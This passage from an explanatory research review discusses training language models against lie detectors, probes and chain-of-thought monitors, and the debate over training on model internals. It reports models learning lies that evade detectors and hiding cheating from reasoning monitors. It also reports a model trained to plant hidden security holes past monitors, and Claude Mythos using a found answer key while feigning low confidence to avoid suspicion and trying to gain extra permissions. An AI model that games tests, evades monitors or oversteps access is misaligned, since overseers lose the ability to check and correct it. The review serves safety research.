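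With GRPO, the result depended on the detector's true positive rate, which is the share of lies it catches. When the rate was below about 70%, more than 85% of the trained model's responses were deceptive, and the training detector missed most of them. At high rates the models became mostly honest, and one trained with a detector at a 95% rate lied in 8% of its responses.

The 70% threshold is surprisingly high. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average chance that the annotators prefer a lie is

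0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t,

which exceeds one half only when t is below about 38%. A policy that lied at random would therefore lose reward at a detection rate of 60%. The GRPO policies still lied at that rate, so they must have found the kinds of lie that the detector missed, and the reward model must have learned to favour them. The detector's blind spots reached the policy even though the policy never trained against the detector directly.

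A more powerful reward model, trained directly on the assigned rewards, generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. A reward model that fits its labels more accurately also reproduces the detector's mistakes more accurately.

A stronger KL penalty reduced deception when the detector was mediocre. With a detection rate of about 68%, models trained with a KL coefficient below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time, but deception fell towards zero as the coefficient increased. At very low coefficients, the model began every answer with the same phrase about responding with caution. With a detection rate of about 91%, the coefficient mattered much less, probably because the data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn from.

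DPO kept the deception rate below 25% at realistic detection rates. Because DPO trains on fixed pairs, the model can't search for wordings that escape the detector. The deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in line with how often the annotators preferred lies.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a method with little exploration, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that plays no part in labelling. The exact thresholds come from a single dataset with simulated annotators, and the starting models had already been trained for honesty. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that frontier developers would accept such a strong KL penalty, since recent training methods for reasoning models use ever weaker ones.

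Lowering the detector's threshold could catch some of the evasive models. Most of their lies scored just low enough to pass during training, but many still scored well above honest answers, so the scores contained useful information that the fixed threshold discarded.

### Splitting a learned reward into parts

The previous two methods require someone to name the problem before training. *IR³*, by Beigi and colleagues, starts from a finished model and tries to infer what the model learned from its reward. The method needs only responses from the model before and after reward-based training, so it also works when the original reward model is unavailable.

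For each prompt, the researchers take one response from the trained model and several from the earlier one, and train a network R to pick out the first:

P(response i comes from the trained model) = exp(R(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(yⱼ)).

When there is only one earlier response, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the trained model's response is the preferred one. The method works because reward-based training ideally multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β). The factor by which training changes a response's probability therefore determines that response's reward, up to a constant for each prompt. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89.

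The network ends in a linear readout, which makes the reward easy to split. If a sparse autoencoder rewrites the last activation as a sum of latents, h ≈ Σ aᵢ dᵢ + c, then

R ≈ Σ (w · dᵢ) aᵢ + constant.

Each latent makes its own positive or negative contribution to the reward. This split follows from the network's arithmetic and doesn't rely on the independence assumption behind Bhalla and colleagues' correction. But it is only as accurate as the autoencoder's reconstruction, and a single latent may still mix good and bad qualities.

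Beigi and colleagues assign a latent to the hacking part of the reward if, on known hacks, it raises the reward and its average contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such latents, which corresponded to verbosity, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a reward that favoured excessive refusal, they found 19, including latents for stock refusals and hedging.

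The earlier comparison of penalty weights used the resulting clean and hacking parts. The researchers also tried a repair without reinforcement learning. They sampled several responses per prompt, kept the one with the highest clean reward minus hacking penalty, and fine-tuned the model on the kept responses that showed little hacking. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 11.5%. This drop was slightly smaller than with the reinforcement-learning methods, but the repair used about half the compute.

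The method repairs a model only after the developer has paid for the flawed training. It also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hack, so it doesn't help with a hack nobody has noticed.

### Choosing a method

A conventional reward model suits broad goals such as helpfulness, where people can compare answers but can't list everything that makes one better. A reader suits a specific, known problem, particularly one that may not be visible in the text. If the problem is a bias in an existing reward model, the reader can be attached to that model, where the policy can't directly alter the activations. A developer who has only the finished model can use a reconstruction such as *IR³*.

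Probes can supply most of the reward when they measure success at the task and checking each answer directly would take too many resources. Both conditions held for corrections of false claims, but even there the researchers needed separate scores for legibility and substance.

An activation penalty usually measures something the answer should not contain, so it can't replace a task reward. With the penalty alone, an empty reply could score as well as a good answer, which is why the long harmlessness runs ended in repetitive moralising. A task reward scores the good answer higher, and the penalty then helps to choose between responses with equal or nearly equal task rewards.

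## The dispute over training on model internals

Some AI safety researchers object to any training signal taken from a model's internals. They want to reserve interpretability, the study of what a network computes, for checking models after training. Others think this rules out a useful method too early. Most of the argument has taken place in blog posts and comment threads, but the experiments described so far can test several of its claims.

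### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument against training on model internals in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that penalising a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought favours models with fewer bad thoughts, but also models whose bad thoughts are harder to detect. In his view, researchers are not on course to overcome such difficulties in time and may get only one serious attempt, though he doesn't claim that overcoming them is impossible.

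In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned the objection into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on a technique for analysing that method. He argues that people use those techniques to detect misbehaviour, and that training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Steven Byrnes defends some training on internals in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), but calls this argument completely right.

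Matt MacDermott has put numbers on what a developer could lose, in an example that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises. Suppose that 90% of training recipes produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but models can easily learn to get around it. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, every model learns to pass, and the chance that the result is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead leaves the test out of training, discards any model that fails and tries another recipe, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

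0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Only 18% of models pass, so getting one that passes takes five or six attempts on average. The example assumes that getting around the test is easier than becoming aligned, which is the point in dispute. In the forbidden-file task, the penalty changed the behaviour itself.

*The Story So Far*, an overview of interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes what an interpretability tool can reveal when a model hasn't been trained against it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, found an answer key while exploring the computer it was running on. Anthropic then used a second network, trained to translate activations into English, to interpret the model's activations. The translation said that the model intended to give the correct answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. Such translators sometimes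 guess, but the model's actual answer supports the translation, since it was correct and expressed low confidence. If Anthropic had trained the model to avoid activations that produced such translations, the warning might have disappeared while the cheating continued.

### Evidence from chains of thought

Mowshowitz's rule drew on *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper about chains of thought (CoTs), the reasoning that models write out before their answers. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts how Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks with a monitor that checked its CoT for signs of cheating. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in the CoT.

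Baker and colleagues gave the monitor the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits, to isolate the effect on the chain of thought. Josh Levy pointed out in a comment that this also made hiding the intention the easiest way to avoid the penalty, since the model could keep the cheat and change only the explanation. If the monitor had covered the actions too, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheat.

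An Anthropic experiment gives Levy some support. In *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden security holes into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor read only the final code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler holes. When a monitor also read the reasoning, the model had an incentive to argue that the code was harmless. With both monitors active, the model couldn't use its reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the reasoning monitor. The researchers directly rewarded the misbehaviour, so this was a hard test for the monitors. But Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, and a more capable one might succeed.

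In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues propose a way to predict these outcomes. They split the reward into a term for the output and a term for the chain of thought (CoT). If the best output requires reasoning that the CoT term penalises, the terms are in conflict, and the framework predicts that the CoT will become less informative. Terms that don't affect each other should leave it as informative as before, and terms that favour the same thing should make it more informative. In their experiments, conflicting terms made CoTs less informative and were difficult to optimise.

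The same idea fits the probe experiments reasonably well, since the task reward and the penalty conflicted much more on the hard programming problems than in the forbidden-file task.

The CoT result is only indirect evidence about probes. A policy gradient directly changes the probability of each word that a CoT monitor reads, but no gradient passes through a detached probe score to the activations. Developers can also fit new probes after training, on other data or at other layers, whereas no CoT monitor will find reasoning that a model has stopped writing down and carries out in its activations. People also rely on CoTs because they can read them without special tools, so damaging a CoT does more harm than damaging one probe.

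Training against probes is in some ways riskier than training against CoT monitors. An attached score gives training precise information about how to change the activations, which no CoT monitor does. The obfuscated policies in the *Obfuscation Atlas* showed that even a detached score can favour misleading text, so a probe penalty may damage the CoT as well.

### Nanda's case for research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the ten-seed coding study, argues that people should study the technique before deciding whether to forbid it. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he points out that all training pushes a model towards some proxy for good behaviour. Researchers usually accept this for outputs but not for CoTs, and he sees no fundamental reason to rule it out for internals. Using internals may also let developers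 specify things they can't specify through outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

John Wentworth accepts the comparison between training on internals and training on outputs but draws the opposite conclusion. He considers training on human ratings of outputs a uniquely terrible way to align a model, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and leaves the problems that are hardest to detect. The comparison makes it harder to object to one kind of training and not the other, but it doesn't settle which side is right.

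Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that a developer who trains on outputs can still look for problems at earlier stages, first in the CoT and then in the activations. After training on the activations, the developer has no earlier stage to check. If the bad behaviour disappears, the developer can't easily rule out that the model has merely learned to hide it.

Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or a network that describes activations in words may still work. He also doubts that the tools at risk are reliable enough to protect no matter what, and says he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. Deception probes perform poorly on unfamiliar data, which supports his doubt. But the Mythos example suggests that other tools are becoming useful for checking models, so damaging them would be a greater loss.

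His most testable claim is that training tends to take the easiest route, so an intervention only has to be harder to evade than the intended behaviour is to learn. The claim matches the contrast between the forbidden-file task and the hard programming problems. It also means that judging a probe's safety requires knowing how hard the honest solution is.

Nanda worries most about probes that the trainer keeps refitting, since refitting pressures the model to become unreadable to any probe. One commenter saw no reason to expect this, arguing that a model that has so far only moved a feature to another linear direction will probably do so again. The evidence is mixed. Frequent refitting hid the feature from linear probes in the small residual network but not in language models.

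Another commenter expected reinforcement learning to do more damage than gradients through a probe, because it would teach the model to avoid many probes rather than one. That prediction failed in the harmlessness experiment, where the original monitor worked much better after detached training than after attached training. It may still hold when a model evades detection by changing its wording, which could mislead any reader of the text.

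Nanda also thought the technique posed little immediate risk, since large developers would find it a "massive pain" to add to their training software. A commenter estimated that adding a probe score to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". The thread also includes the argument that a reward model with a linear readout is already a probe, and that years of using reward models have not ruined interpretability. This is weak evidence about probes on the policy's own activations, because training a policy doesn't change the activations of a separate reward model.

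### Byrnes's conditional defence

Byrnes thinks that straightforwardly training language models on their internals is almost certainly a very bad idea, but that the human brain does something similar without failing in the most obvious way. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. He argues that some part of the brain must therefore detect a belief and turn it into a reward, much as a probe does in training.

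In his simplified picture, the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, using prediction errors for beliefs and rewards for desires. A reward that depends on a belief can therefore change what a person wants, but it cannot directly alter the belief so that the detector misses it.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. If the system happens to follow the second plan, the reward makes it more likely to do so again, even though the reward didn't create that plan. If a plan halfway to the second one also earns a little extra reward, the system can reach the second plan in steps. This is how training reinforced the missed hack in the four-rollout example.

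Language models have no known division between beliefs and desires. A commenter suggested gradient routing, a method that restricts some updates to chosen parameters, so that rewards from a probe would change only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter added that such parameters may not exist, and that it's unclear how to create them without making the model less capable.

The closest arrangement tested so far computes the score on a frozen model. This removes the direct route to evasion that worries Byrnes, but the model being trained can still learn to produce text that gets a low score.

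### Whether the reader captures the right thing

Another view is that the danger depends on how closely the tool that reads a model's activations tracks the reasoning behind the misbehaviour. If the model could hide a thought from the tool only by damaging its own reasoning, it would do worse by hiding the thought than by behaving well. If it can store the same information in another form without any such damage, a strong incentive to misbehave will probably lead it to evade the tool. On this view, anyone who proposes a penalty should first explain why the model would find it harder to disguise the feature than to give up the behaviour.

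A single linear direction rarely meets this standard, because a network that still needs a blocked feature can rebuild it along another direction. Yet a linear reader was enough in the forbidden-file task, where the model had little to gain from hiding. The experiments therefore support this view's claim about incentives, but its claim about deeper readers remains untested because none of them used a reader that a language model had been shown to be unable to evade.

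Even when a feature is measured accurately, the trainer may misunderstand what it does. *The Story So Far* describes how Anthropic examined cases where Mythos tried to gain extra permissions on its computer. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, so the researchers tried suppressing them. The model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those features to recognise risky actions and hold back. Penalising the features during training might have a different effect from suppressing them at run time. But it would still lower the reward for noticing a danger, whether the model then stopped or went ahead.

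### Keeping one monitor untouched

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sees no strong principled reason to allow training on behaviour and forbid training on CoTs or other signals. But he thinks the developer must keep some test of what the model is really thinking out of training, and must not train on anything remotely similar to it. He considers the CoT the best candidate, and would prefer to have several such tests.

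The rule permits a probe penalty as long as another good check remains. Deciding what counts as "remotely similar" is the difficult part, as MacDermott's example can show. In that example, a model that passed the first test had a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose a second test also passes 90% of aligned models, including 90% of the aligned models that passed the first. The value of the second test then depends on how many misaligned models pass both.

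| Share of misaligned models passing the first test that also pass the second | Chance that a model passing both is aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the second test adds nothing, although it may look as accurate as the first when used alone. The same could easily happen with two deception probes fitted to the same kinds of lie, because both may miss a kind that was missing from both sets of examples.

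Monitors that start with different errors can also deteriorate together. Wehner and Fritz raise the concern that a monitor may become unreliable once it is used as a training target. In their toxicity experiments, held-out probes still worked well. In the long harmlessness run on Mistral, however, original probes at most other layers deteriorated too, so holding out one of those would have given little protection.

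Refitting a monitor doesn't always help. In the *Obfuscation Atlas*, ordinary training on a coding task reduced the AUROC of general deception probes, including ones fitted after training, from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe for hard-coded answers had a perfect AUROC, but a developer would have to know about the hard-coding to build such a probe. The trained models had also become more likely to call hard-coding acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deception.

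To measure whether two monitors fail together, researchers need models known to evade one of them. They can create such models deliberately, but the results may not apply to evasion that arises by accident in a much larger training run. A held-out monitor also becomes less independent with use. MacDermott's figure of 50% is for a developer who draws a new training recipe after each failure. A developer who keeps adjusting one recipe until the model passes is slowly optimising against the test.

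*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that if monitors are diverse enough, training against all of them might produce good behaviour far more often than hidden misbehaviour. The Anthropic experiment with two monitors makes this plausible. But a developer who trained against every monitor would have no independent way to check whether the training had worked, and the post itself says that holding some monitors back may be very important.

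The same post proposes that when the detector finds a problem, the developer could repair the loophole in the training environment, or write down the principle that the model broke and train it to reason about that principle. This puts less direct pressure on the detector than a penalty does, but some pressure remains because the detector's findings still influence what the model trains on next.

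### What developers say and what Goodfire sells

Developers' statements on this question are mostly about chains of thought (CoTs). OpenAI's deliberative alignment method teaches a model to reason about written safety rules. According to the post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, OpenAI's paper on the method says that the judge used for the reward doesn't see the CoT. An earlier stage does train the model to imitate CoTs that follow the rules. Sam Bowman of Anthropic has also said that the judge in his company's alignment training doesn't see the CoT, although Anthropic has repeatedly trained on CoTs by accident. The post describes current practice as involving little or no training against detectors that read a model's internals.

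*The Story So Far* reports only checks and run-time experiments from the Mythos system card, Anthropic's published safety assessment of the model. For example, Anthropic used a probe to estimate that the model recognised it was in a test 8 to 17% of the time. When the researchers suppressed this recognition, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Training the model to keep the probe's readings low would have made this check harder to interpret.

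Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards* and several other main results on this technique, openly aims to change what models learn. In its statement on "intentional design", Goodfire describes using interpretability to predict what training data would teach a model, then intervening so that the model learns something else, and it says it isn't attached to any one technique. In July 2026 the company announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and a reproduction of the *Features as Rewards* method on that platform. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that training on internals is safe. This makes independent replication more important, particularly since Wong and colleagues got much less favourable results with probe penalties on coding tasks.

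Some critics object only to selling the research, not to the research itself. In the thread under Nanda's post, a commenter said the real complaint was that Goodfire planned to help frontier developers use internals in training in exchange for money. Nanda thought this unlikely, partly from talking to the company. He argued that there are only about five such customers and that any of them could rediscover the methods for less than Goodfire would want to charge. He thought companies that fine-tune open models would be a more natural market. The commenter was relieved, but another participant still couldn't see where investors expected more than $1.2 billion in future profits to come from, if not from frontier training.

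The distinction between research and sale matters less if developers adopt whatever appears to work. Schoen expects them to treat a technique as safe until somebody proves that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour, and he thinks they should instead have to prove that it doesn't. Nanda replied that proof of harm would be easy to produce, and that he would probably assign the work to a junior researcher. He also set a higher standard for that proof, requiring critics to show either that the technique had produced misleading evaluation results without achieving its purpose, or that it had broken an interpretability tool that people needed.
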